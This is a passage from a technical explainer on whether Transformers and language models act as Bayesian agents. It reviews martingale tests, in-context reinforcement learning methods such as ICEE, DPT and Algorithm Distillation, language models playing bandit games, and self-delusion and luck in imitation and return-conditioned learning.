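The two exceptions were Bernoulli tests of GDPT, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Yet in Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, although its action probabilities differed. Good decisions therefore don't show that an agent has the right beliefs.

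The results for DPT' are weaker evidence than they appear, because even a perfect DPT' would fail the martingale test. Suppose machine A always pays 0.5, and machine B always pays 0 or always pays 1, with equal probability. A perfect DPT' generates "B, 1" half the time, when B is best, and "A, 0.5" the other half. After "B, 1", B is certainly the best machine. After "A, 0.5", the chance that B is best stays at 50%, since a reward from A gives no information about B. The average is therefore 75% rather than the original 50%. This drift occurs because DPT' generates rewards only from the best machine, but they are added to the context as ordinary observations.

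A perfect GDPT would pass, because its training records include disappointing rewards from B, so the trained GDPT's failures are better evidence of a departure from Bayesian inference. But each of its 80 tests used a single fixed starting context, and many used the same one, so they amount to far fewer than 80 independent checks.

### What a tiny p-value shows

Most of the p-values were extremely small, and many were below 10⁻³⁰⁰. They leave no doubt that the models violate the conditions as tested, but they don't measure how large the violations are.

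No trained network meets a mathematical condition exactly, so a test with enough environments will reject almost any network. Suppose that sorting the context lowers the probability of one of two actions by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between environments. A difference this small would hardly affect which machine an agent plays, but with 5,000 environments the p-value is about 10⁻¹²². With 20 environments, the same effect gives a p-value of about 0.14, and the model passes.

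The test can also miss large effects. If sorting raised an action's probability by 0.2 in half of the environments and lowered it by 0.2 in the other half, the average change would be zero. Averaging the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities would measure the violation more directly.

The altered contexts were also unlike typical training data. Sorting puts all the low rewards first, which almost never happens in ordinary play. The replacement rewards in Gaussian bandits had a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 around each action's average, compared with 0.3 for the real noise. An exact Bayesian predictor with the correct noise level would make the same predictions after either change. But the log loss hardly constrains a network's predictions after histories that almost never occur, so a network could fail these tests and still be close to Bayesian on ordinary contexts.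 GDPT's martingale failures are harder to explain this way, at least over short continuations.

### Are positional encodings to blame?

Attention alone does not account for token order, so most Transformers add a positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. The encoding is essential for language, where order affects meaning, but it also lets a model treat HHT and THH differently. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) traced order sensitivity to this encoding.

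In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B made predictions from the same examples in different orders. Restarting the position numbering within each example, with nothing else changed, reduced the variance between orders by a factor of 21 but raised the log loss by about 3%. In another experiment, small Transformers were trained on coin flips with one of four types of positional encoding or with none. The version without an encoding could not distinguish one order from another, so its predictions were necessarily identical in every order, up to rounding error.

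These experiments explain sensitivity to order, which is only one way to violate the conditions. As the counterexample from Mittal and colleagues showed, a predictor can ignore the order of its context and still drift when it generates data. TabPFN, the prior-fitted network for tables, ignores the order of its rows, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) found that it drifts. Nagler and Rügamer gave it 25 numbers from a skewed distribution and had it generate up to 1,000 more, adding each one to the dataset. Its average predictive distribution should have stayed the same, but it first grew wider and later became skewed towards high values.

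Chen and colleagues removed order from DPT and DPT' and reached a similar conclusion, that sensitivity to order is not the main cause of the violations. They dropped the positional encoding, let all positions attend to one another and averaged the results. Sorting then had no effect, but both models still failed every reward-replacement test in Gaussian bandits, and DPT' failed every martingale test. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the replacement rewards were unusually noisy and even a perfect DPT' would fail the martingale test. Chen and colleagues also could not make this change to GDPT, which has to read its context in order. Nagler and Rügamer's result doesn't have these problems, although it comes from a single small example.

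### How much inconsistency is too much?

Chlon and colleagues also argue that the conditions are the wrong standard. On their view, a sequence model should be judged by its log loss, and violations matter only as far as they raise it. They prove that if the order of the examples is irrelevant, the average excess loss from using one random order has two parts:

average excess loss = excess loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of using a single order

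Suppose the correct chance of heads is 0.667, and a model predicts 0.64 with the flips in one order and 0.70 in another. The excess loss, averaged over the two orders, is 0.0030 bits. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.67, which has an excess loss of 0.00004 bits. Nearly all of the excess loss therefore comes from using a single order, and it is small even though the two predictions are six percentage points apart.

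The harm to predictions was also small in real models. With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the excess loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probability of the correct answer varied across orderings of the examples with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over 16 orders lowered the log loss by 0.0023 nats, from about 0.72.

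Chlon and colleagues then checked whether the Qwen models were just reporting observed frequencies. After only four symbols from a four-letter alphabet, the raw frequencies give zero probability to any letter that hasn't appeared. The 7B model's order-averaged predictions gave unseen letters some probability, and were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies by 0.76 bits. This is good evidence that the model allows for uncertainty when data are scarce. By 256 symbols, the Bayesian answer and the raw frequencies are almost identical, so the small losses there don't show which one the models follow.

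Log loss is a reasonable standard for judging individual predictions, but it is too lenient for judging estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which depend on small changes between predictions. After 50 heads and 50 tails, for example, the estimate depends on a rise of 0.005 in the predicted chance of heads after one imagined head. If the second prediction is 0.005 too low, the estimated epistemic variance falls to zero, and if it is 0.005 too high, the estimate doubles. Either error raises the expected log loss by less than 0.0001 bits.

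The measured errors are larger than that. After 256 flips, Qwen2.5-7B's predicted chance of heads differed from the Bayesian one by about 4 percentage points on average. The posterior standard deviation of the coin's bias is then at most about 3 percentage points. So the model's error was typically larger than the uncertainty we would want to measure, even though its log loss was close to ideal. The posterior variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n observations, so Falck and colleagues accept only violations that shrink faster than 1/n.

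Nagler and Rügamer argue that sampling long continuations from a model without the martingale property gives meaningless results, so they take only the first prediction from TabPFN and update it with a separate formula that has the property by construction. On eight real datasets, their 90% intervals for a high quantile contained a reference value 79% to 99% of the time, compared with 57% to 90% for the bootstrap. Fortini and colleagues object that the result describes the uncertainty of a hybrid of TabPFN and the formula, rather than TabPFN's own.

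Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, use TabPFN throughout. They point out that the martingale property guarantees that continuations settle down, but that a weaker condition is enough. This condition allows some drift at each step, provided the total over all future steps is finite. The coin model that overstates heads by 0.01 fails even this condition, because its drifts add up without limit. TabPFN also appeared to fail, since its total was still growing after 1,000 generated outcomes, but by then the drift at each step was too small to distinguish from rounding error.

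In practice, the quantities that Ng and colleagues estimated, such as regression coefficients, usually settled after about 500 generated rows. Across 30 artificial and real data sources, their intervals contained the correct value about as often as intended. In a test with real inputs and artificial outcomes, their 95% intervals contained the correct value 98% of the time, compared with 76% for those from a conventional Bayesian model. On a few small datasets with too little variety, the continuations spiked or diverged.

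This is the best evidence that a predictor can violate the martingale property and still give useful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. It applies to summaries of a whole table, where errors in individual predictions can partly cancel, and to continuations too short for much drift to build up. Anyone using a language model this way would have to check, for each new kind of data, that errors partly cancel and drift stays small.

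### Training on Bayesian examples

If the violations come from a mismatch between training and test data, training on data that resembles the test data should reduce them. Falck and colleagues tried this with the smaller GPT-3 (2.7 billion parameters), which had done badly on the coin tests. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 sequences averaging 75 flips, each from a coin with a randomly chosen bias. By the log-loss argument, this should push the model towards the posterior predictive distribution for a uniform prior. The fine-tuned model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the checks. Fine-tuning on artificial patient records had a similar effect.

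Small networks trained from scratch on coin flips do better, though not perfectly. In Chlon and colleagues' experiment, the excess loss after 200 flips was about 0.002 bits per flip averaged over orders, and between 0.005 and 0.010 for the worst order sampled. Fortini and colleagues checked whether their own coin-trained Transformer met the condition behind their variance formula, which requires drifts to cancel out in the long run and is weaker than even the finite-drift condition. The network's behaviour was consistent with this condition. They describe this result as the first positive evidence that a trained Transformer meets any condition of this family.

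## Do models trained on recorded actions explore when they are uncertain?

An agent that always takes the action that looks best so far may never discover a better one, and an agent that chooses at random keeps wasting turns on bad actions. Thompson sampling avoids both problems, because its choices become less random as the agent learns.

Take the earlier choice between an old slot machine, which pays out half the time, and a new one that nobody has tried. With a uniform prior over the new machine's chance of paying out, the agent's beliefs depend on the results as follows:

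| Record of the new machine | Predicted chance of a payout | Chance that it is the better machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No plays | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 losses | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 win | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 7 wins in 10 plays | 0.667 | 0.887 |
| 63 wins in 94 plays | 0.667 | over 0.999 |

Thompson sampling plays the new machine with the probability in the last column. The predicted payout is the same for the bottom three records, but the agent plays the old machine a quarter of the time after a single win and almost never after 94 plays. The payouts are equally noisy in all three, so the change comes entirely from the drop in the agent's epistemic uncertainty.

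A sequence model can explore by generating imagined rewards, as in Thompson sampling via autoregressive generation. Researchers have also trained Transformers to output actions directly. Whether these models explore depends heavily on which actions they learn to predict.

### Asking for a better episode

The Decision Transformer learns from episodes in which each step carries a return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. To use the trained model, someone enters a high return-to-go, and the model outputs actions that tended to precede such returns in the data. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there is little reason to expect the model to act sensibly if the requested return is higher than any in the data. The model also takes in only one episode at a time, so it can't use discoveries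 from earlier episodes.

Dai and colleagues' method, In-context Exploration-Exploitation (ICEE), puts many episodes of the same game into one context. The model predicts each action a from the current observation o, the history H of this and earlier episodes, and a desired return R. With the ordinary log loss, its predictions approach

p(a | R, o, H) ∝ π(a | o) × p(R | a, o, H)

where π is the policy that collected the data. The factor π causes the bias towards recorded behaviour. Suppose the recorded players went left 90% of the time, although going right was four times as likely to bring a high return:

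| Action | Recorded frequency | Chance of a high return | Model's probability, uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.8 |

To remove the bias, Dai and colleagues multiply the loss on each recorded action by u/π(a | o), where u is the probability of that action under uniformly random play. The weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for left and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for right, so each move to the right counts nine times as much as a move to the left. Calculating these weights requires knowing how likely the recorded policy was to take each action.

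ICEE also receives a label for each episode, which is 1 if the total reward is higher than in every earlier episode of that game and 0 otherwise. In a new game, the label is always set to 1, so the agent favours actions in proportion to their chance of leading to a new record. Before it has found a hidden goal, many directions could lead to one, so it tries different directions. After finding the goal, it can head straight there. A second network predicts the return for the rest of the episode, and the agent samples its target return from those predictions, with extra weight on high returns.

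The resulting action probabilities reflect randomness in the returns as well as the model's ignorance. In the example above, the corrected model goes left 20% of the time even if it has learned both chances exactly, because going left sometimes brings a high return. More experience would not make its choices less random. Sampling one imagined reward for each action and choosing the action with the highest one has a similar flaw. Dai and colleagues tested ICEE only on problems without noisy rewards, so their experiments don't measure how much this matters.

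### Searching for low points and hidden goals

In one set of experiments, Dai and colleagues applied ICEE to Bayesian optimisation, the search for the lowest point of an unknown function in as few evaluations as possible. The standard approach fits a Gaussian process to the values found so far and next evaluates the point with the highest expected improvement. Dai and colleagues trained ICEE on functions drawn from a Gaussian process. The training records came from a procedure that needed little compute, had access to each function's values, and picked low points more often than high ones.

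They then tested ICEE on 16 standard functions of two variables, with five trials per function and 1,024 candidate points per trial. ICEE approached the minimum about as efficiently as the Gaussian-process method and took far less computing time, because it didn't have to fit a new model after every evaluation. A version without the bias correction did noticeably worse, and random search did much worse. Some of these functions have many local minima, where a purely greedy search can get stuck, so this is good evidence that ICEE explores usefully.

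The other experiments used games with hidden goals. In Dark Room, the agent starts each episode in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and earns 1 point for every step it spends on a goal square. It observes its own position but not the goal's. An episode lasts 20 steps, so an agent that went straight to the goal and stayed there would average about 16 points. In Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, earning 1 point for each.

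The data-collecting policy knew where the goal was. At each step, it moved towards the goal with probability 1 − ε and otherwise took an action that brought it no closer, with a new ε between 0 and 1 for each episode. Dai and colleagues also trained two imitators that received no return labels. One saw the episodes in their original order, and the other saw them sorted from the most random to the least. The table gives average points in a single episode over 100 new games:

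| Method | Dark Room, episode 10 | Episode 30 | Episode 50 | Key-to-Door, episode 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICEE | 8.15 | 12.37 | 13.61 | 1.84 |
| Imitator, sorted episodes | 0.05 | 3.83 | 12.48 | 1.77 |
| Imitator, unsorted episodes | 3.74 | 4.51 | 4.03 | 0.94 |
| Decision Transformer (one episode at a time) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 0.34 |
| Data-collecting policy | 5.13 | 5.13 | 5.13 | 1.10 |

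By the last episode, ICEE performed far better than the average behaviour in its data. The imitator trained on sorted data nearly matched it, and the confidence intervals for their scores overlap. ICEE's main advantage was that it improved faster, but the comparison overstates this advantage because the sorted data taught the imitator to play badly at first, regardless of what it had found.

A harder test of the bias correction used training data from a policy that went left two-thirds of the time regardless of the goal, while the goal in the test games was always on the right. ICEE clearly outperformed the version without the correction, and the sorted imitator failed. The correction kept enough probability on moves to the right for the agent to search there.

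### Does falling randomness show growing knowledge?

Dai and colleagues also measured the entropy of ICEE's action probabilities, which fell steadily from episode to episode. They interpret this as a sign that the agent explores while it lacks information and acts confidently once it has that information.

Imitation alone could produce the same curve. The sorted imitator was trained on data in which later episodes were less random, so its entropy could fall even if it never inferred the goal's location. This explanation doesn't directly apply to ICEE, whose training data had no such trend because ε was drawn separately for each episode.

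However, requiring the agent to set a new record can also lower the entropy. Suppose the goal is five steps from the start and the agent already knows where the goal is. It can waste up to ten moves and still beat a record of 5 points, but it must take a shortest route to beat a record of 15. As the record rises, fewer actions allow the agent to beat it, so the entropy can fall without the agent learning anything more about the goal.

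The rising scores are stronger evidence than the falling entropy. The agent's current observation doesn't reveal the goal, and the Decision Transformer, which couldn't use earlier episodes, scored only 1.86. ICEE must therefore have extracted the goal's location from its own history. This doesn't show that its actions were random by the right amount before it had that information. Comparing the agent's choices with the exact posterior after every step would test this more directly, and the posterior can be calculated because Dark Room has only 81 possible goals.

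### Copying a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a Transformer to explore by training it to copy agents that were still learning (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*). Their method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a separate agent on each of many tasks and records everything it does throughout training. A Transformer then learns to predict each action from the preceding episodes. Since the recorded agents improve over time, the Transformer can predict their actions well only by learning how earlier results lead to better behaviour. On a new task, it adds its own episodes to the context and improves without changing its weights.

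In one experiment, a Transformer was trained on records of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm playing slot machines with ten arms. UCB picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus that shrinks as the arm is played more. The rewarding arms were odd-numbered in 95% of training cases and even-numbered in 95% of test cases, but the Transformer still did nearly as well as UCB in the test.

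A Transformer trained only on expert play did poorly on the same test and failed to learn in most of the other environments. An expert who knows the best arm has no reason to search for it, so expert records contain little exploration to copy. The context also has to be long enough to show improvement, and in one of the grid worlds, near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

The imitator can even improve in fewer episodes than the algorithm it copies. In the grid worlds, the source algorithm ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, each learning from the others' experience. The Transformer was trained on the history of a single copy, in which the agent improved unusually quickly per episode. Laskin and colleagues got a similar speed-up from a single-agent source by keeping only every tenth episode.

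Algorithm Distillation shows that a model trained on offline data can explore, but its exploration is copied from the recorded learner. The model's action probabilities predict what that learner would do next, which may be too cautious or too reckless given what is known about the task. Copying a learner also makes action entropy harder to interpret. UCB, for example, uses no randomness except to break ties. A perfect copy of it would explore with action entropy close to zero, so low entropy doesn't imply low uncertainty about the task.

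### Predicting the best action

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) of Lee and colleagues is instead trained to predict the optimal action in a task's current state, given that state and some recorded interactions with the task. The recorded interactions can come from a random policy, but whoever prepares the training data must know the optimal action.

By the log-loss argument, the best possible prediction is the posterior probability that each action is optimal:

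p(a is best | data) = the sum of p(task | data) over all tasks in which a is best

The last column of the table shows this distribution for the slot-machine example. A DPT that samples its action from it is doing Thompson sampling, although it has learned only to predict labels. If each task has a single best action, knowing the task would be enough to predict the label with certainty, so all the entropy in an ideal DPT's output is epistemic. Training on optimal actions rather than rewards removes the noise that makes ordinary one-step predictions ambiguous.

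In games with several steps per episode, posterior sampling picks one guess about the goal and follows it for the whole episode. In Dark Room, an agent that sampled a new guess at every step might wander back and forth between guesses. The version of DPT in Lee and colleagues' theorem therefore also receives the earlier states and actions of the current episode, so it can act consistently with one guess. They prove that this version produces the same distribution of behaviour as posterior sampling, provided that the network fits its training distribution perfectly.

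They also assume that the data-collecting policy chose actions using only what could be observed. ICEE's grid-world data would break this assumption because the policy that collected it had access to the goal. When the assumption holds, two data-collecting policies that cover the same range of actions lead to the same ideal DPT.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a more general theory of this kind of training, in which one algorithm collects the context and another supplies the actions to predict. DPT is the special case in which the second algorithm always supplies the optimal action.

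Lee and colleagues first tested DPT on five-armed bandits with noisy rewards. Over 500 plays, its regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling, and it handled noise levels absent from training. When it had to choose one arm based on a fixed dataset, it took the most probable action. This worked much better than picking the arm with the highest average reward, because an average can be misleading when an arm has only a few plays.

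DPT could also outperform the algorithm that collected its data. In one experiment with linear bandits, the data came from a form of Thompson sampling that ignored the connection between the arms' rewards. DPT learned to use this connection and performed almost as well as an algorithm that had been given it in advance.

On a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room with goals not used in training, DPT earned 61.5 points when given records of random play that averaged 1.1. Without any records, it found the goals faster than Algorithm Distillation did. Lee and colleagues also replaced the optimal actions with those of agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and DPT performed about as well. This makes the method more practical, because an exact optimal policy is often unavailable.

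These scores support the claim that DPT explores well, but they don't show that it samples exactly from the posterior, and the DPTs that Chen and colleagues trained failed tests that an exact posterior sampler would pass. Even an ideal DPT can fail to seek out useful information. Suppose a sign in a corner of the room shows where the goal is, but no direct route to any possible goal passes it. Walking to the sign is never the optimal action for someone who knows the task, so it never appears as a training label, and the model would never go to read the sign even if it represented its uncertainty correctly.

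Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, extended DPT to tasks in which the agent never sees a reward. Its context instead contains comparisons showing which of two actions, or two whole episodes, was better. One version still learns to predict optimal actions, so the same argument applies, with the posterior now based on the comparisons. Other versions learn from comparisons alone. Dong and colleagues report performance comparable to methods trained with rewards across bandits, navigation and continuous control.

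### Language models playing bandits

A general-purpose language model can play a bandit game if the prompt describes the game and lists the results so far. But ordinary text isn't labelled with the best action given the evidence, so pretraining gives no direct reason to expect the model's choices to match Thompson sampling.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested the older models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main game, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The researchers looked for "suffix failures", in which the model never presses the best button again after some early point. With a basic prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of runs. In a few other set-ups, models avoided such failures but pressed all the buttons about equally often to the end, so they gathered information without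 using it.

The only combination that succeeded on this game was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a summary of each button's plays and average reward. In 3% of its 40 runs, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 100 of 200 rounds. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the summary with the raw list of results, this rose to 12%. The summary is a sufficient statistic for these games, so an exact Bayesian would have done equally well with either. GPT-4 could apparently make reasonable choices when given a summary of the evidence.

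Later work separates drawing conclusions from deciding what to test. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which models fail to act on knowledge they have. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that reasoning before each choice raised models' deliberate exploration to human levels when rewards stayed fixed, but that models still explored less effectively than people when rewards changed over time.

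*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to measure the two abilities separately. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and each of the others shows red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the unusual one. Only the final answer counts, so pressing a button only gathers evidence. If the first press shows red, the probability that the pressed button is the unusual one rises from 0.25 to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375.

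Guiomar and colleagues compared each player's success with that of an optimal player. They attributed part of the shortfall to poor choices of which buttons to test and the rest to poor use of the resulting evidence. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced the shortfall from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the shortfall from poor choices by only 3.0. Several models matched or exceeded people at interpreting evidence, but all 36 combinations of model and setting were worse than people at choosing what to test. That difference was statistically significant in all but one combination.

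The optimal strategy in this game is to keep pressing the most probable available button, so the models' weakness isn't simply too little exploration. But too little exploration is common on other tasks. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple explore-then-exploit strategies consistently beat language models on interactive search tasks. The models often settled near a local maximum early and used most of their remaining attempts there.

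Raising a model's temperature doesn't solve this, because it flattens the token probabilities without directing the extra randomness to the actions the model knows least about. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) studied two-armed bandit games and found that a higher temperature mostly changed how the behaviour looked, while the models still learned slowly and chose rigidly. Building an exploration algorithm around the model is more promising. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites work by Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) in which a language model carried out the steps of posterior sampling explicitly, which worked much better than prompting alone.

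A model's expectations about words can also stop it from exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a game with three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25 points. They changed only the arms' names, using either random strings or the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The misleading version swapped "Highest" and "Lowest". The table gives regret in a version of the game about choosing farm fields, where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst:

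| Player | Random names | Accurate labels | Misleading labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen3 and Gemini did as well as UCB. With misleading labels, Qwen3 and OLMo mostly stuck with the worst arm. Gemini was much more robust, but its regret rose to 0.56 when it recommended clothes with misleading item descriptions. Each result comes from only ten runs.

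It is sensible to start with the arm called "Highest", and a Bayesian agent that believed the labels strongly enough would never try the others. The failure would then lie in the prior, which would have to be extremely strong, because playing each arm once is enough to identify the best. The models also explored much more when the payouts were negative. Subtracting 100 points from every payout doesn't change which arm is best, but it makes the first result worse than a model would predict if its prior favored positive rewards.

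When measurements are noisy, a model must also decide whether to repeat a measurement or try something new. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models a fixed budget of noisy, simulated laboratory measurements. Three spent most of the budget retesting candidates. On one artificial dataset, another model relied too heavily on single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy. The models that retested too much did so partly because they ran out of new candidates to suggest. When given a list of untested candidates, they retested less, and two of them chose much better on real protein data. Excessive retesting can therefore come from failing to generate new candidates as well as from estimating uncertainty poorly.

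## When does learning from recorded actions produce false confidence?

A model can predict recorded actions perfectly and still become much too certain once it starts to act. It may treat its own guesses as if a well-informed expert had made them, or it may choose an action whose high recorded reward came from luck. Neither error shows up in the training loss, because the model still predicts the recorded actions correctly.

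### A guess that looks like evidence

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model trains on records of which door the expert opened and what was behind it, and then has to choose a door itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses an equivalent example with boxes.

Before the expert acts, the model gives each door a probability of 1/2. If the expert opens door 1, the model becomes certain that the prize is there, and it is right:

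P(prize behind door 1 | expert opens door 1) = (1/2 × 1)/(1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

The factors are 1 and 0 because the expert always opens door 1 when the prize is behind it and never opens door 1 when the prize is behind door 2.

When the model has to choose, it samples a door from its 50/50 prediction, say door 1. Its context is now identical to a record in which the expert opened door 1, so it predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain after picking door 2.

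The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, meaning an action that someone sets from outside the process that produced the records. The usual notation is do(open door 1). The model was equally likely to pick door 1 wherever the prize was, so the choice carries no information:

P(prize behind door 1 | do(open door 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when an agent treats its own choice of action as evidence about the world. The agent can learn from an action's results, but not from the fact that it chose the action.

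Conditioning on sampled items is still correct in Thompson sampling via autoregressive generation, because the model simulates the whole record. In the door example, by contrast, the prize is already in place, and the model's choice can't move it.

### Why feedback may not correct it

Opening the door ends the delusion, but the delusion may persist when feedback is noisy. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot-machine game with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

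If an imitator conditions on its own choice of an arm, the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out lowers them by a factor of only 0.75/0.25 = 3. The odds therefore double each time the arm fails:

| Record of one arm, with no others tried | Chance that it is the best, conditioning | Intervening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No plays | 0.20 | 0.20 |
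| 1 failure | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 3 failures | 0.67 | 0.009 |
| 5 failures | 0.89 | 0.001 |

In three simulated runs of 20 rounds, two of the imitators that conditioned on their own actions settled mostly on a wrong arm. One of them played the same arm 19 times, although it gave a reward only five times. All three imitators that treated their actions as interventions mostly played the best arm by the end. Their method is a form of Thompson sampling that copies the expert's behaviour in the sampled task instead of acting optimally.

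In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a similar game over 2,000 steps. They calculated both imitators' probabilities exactly, so imperfect training cannot explain the results. In some settings, the conditioning imitator picked a random arm and repeated it, and was right only one time in five. The intervening imitator matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

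Small changes in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could decide whether conditioning worked. In the example above, if feedback were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, a failure would divide the odds by 19, which outweighs the factor of 6. A less reliable expert would also help, because its choices are weaker evidence.

Swamy and colleagues found signs of the same problem in trained networks. They trained simulated robots to imitate an expert that knew a hidden target speed. An ordinary imitator performed worse when it was given its last five steps, although they contained clues about the target. They also cite reports of driving systems that kept repeating their previous steering, braking or acceleration.

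Self-delusion requires a hidden variable that influenced the expert's actions. If the imitator can see which task it faces, conditioning on its own actions gives the same answer as treating them as interventions. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many domains where observations nearly reveal the task.

### What the remedies require

With an explicit model of the task, we can update on the results of the agent's actions without treating the actions themselves as evidence. A sequence model trained on records usually can't be used this way, because it has learned a single function that treats every earlier action as the expert's.

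Ortega and colleagues propose a different training method called counterfactual teaching. The agent samples an action and takes it, and an expert who knows the task then gives the action they would have taken. The loss depends on the probability the agent gave the expert's action. Since the agent's history now contains its own uninformed choices, it learns in training that those choices are not evidence about the task. Both counterfactual teaching and DAgger, an older method that Swamy and colleagues used in their robot experiments, require an expert who can respond to new situations.

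Other methods need only the original expert records and a chance to act in the environment. Swamy and colleagues prove guarantees for algorithms that compare the imitator's behaviour with the expert's while the imitator acts. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) instead trains a separate network to infer the hidden variable from the imitator's own exploration, then uses that network both to interpret the expert's records and to guide the imitator.

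Ortega and colleagues consider the problem open when only expert records are available. Suppose the agent picks door 2 in training, but the record shows the expert opening door 1. The record doesn't show what would have happened at door 2. Switching to a record that begins with door 2 doesn't help, because in that record the prize is behind door 2. A larger dataset has the same gap, so a solution needs assumptions about the hidden variable.

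### Mistaking luck for skill

A model conditioned on a high target return, like the Decision Transformer, predicts the action that usually came before such a return, which may not be the action with the highest average return.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a choice between a certain 10 points and a 1% chance of 100. Every record with a return of 100 contains the gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 100 gambles every time and earns 1 point on average. ICEE's correction for the policy that collected the data would not help, because the safe action never returns 100.

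A target that the safe action can reach doesn't always solve the problem. In an example from Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, a safe action always earns 1 point. One gamble also earns 1 point half the time, but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third action is another gamble, which never earns exactly 1. The records contain all three actions equally often. Among records that earned 1 point, two-thirds therefore contain the safe action and one-third the first gamble. A model with a target of 1 copies these proportions and earns

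2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

points on average, even with unlimited data.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where no target return makes the model always choose the better of two machines. Suppose one machine pays 1 point 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the records, while the other pays 1 point 10% of the time and appears in 90%. Wins are then equally common on both machines in the records, so a model given a target of 1 plays each half the time. It averages 0.5 points, when always playing the better machine would average 0.9. A target of 0 makes it prefer the worse machine.

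They also prove when this kind of conditioning is safe. Let H be the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Let ε be the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result, and α the smallest chance, across starting situations, that the recorded policy achieves the target. If the target falls by each reward as the agent collects it, then

average target − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

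The bound is zero if actions always have the same results and the target occurs in the data. But if the target is rare, even a little randomness can make the bound too loose to be useful. In the gamble for 100 points, ε is 0.01, and α is 0.005 if half the records gamble. After dividing the rewards by 100 to fit the scale, the bound is 2.02, though the gap can't exceed 1.

As with ICEE, a return target doesn't separate noise from ignorance. If the gamble pays 100 points on a random 1% of plays, its average reward never makes it worth taking. If instead 1% of machines always pay 100 and the rest never pay, trying it once is well worthwhile with a thousand plays left, because it gives up 10 points for a 1% chance of gaining an extra 90 on every later play. A model with a target of 100 makes the same first choice in both cases.

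Return-conditioned policies are still in use. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reweights recorded actions in the same way, by the chance that the target return follows each action.

### Separating choices from chance

Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, which replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. It first clusters the episodes, training the cluster labels to describe the agent's behaviour without helping a second network predict random events. It then trains the policy to condition on each cluster's average return. In the gambling example, an ideal clustering groups episodes by action. The lucky gambles are then labelled with their cluster's average return of −2.5, so a target return of 1 selects only the safe action.

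They compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard method that estimates the average future reward of each action. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
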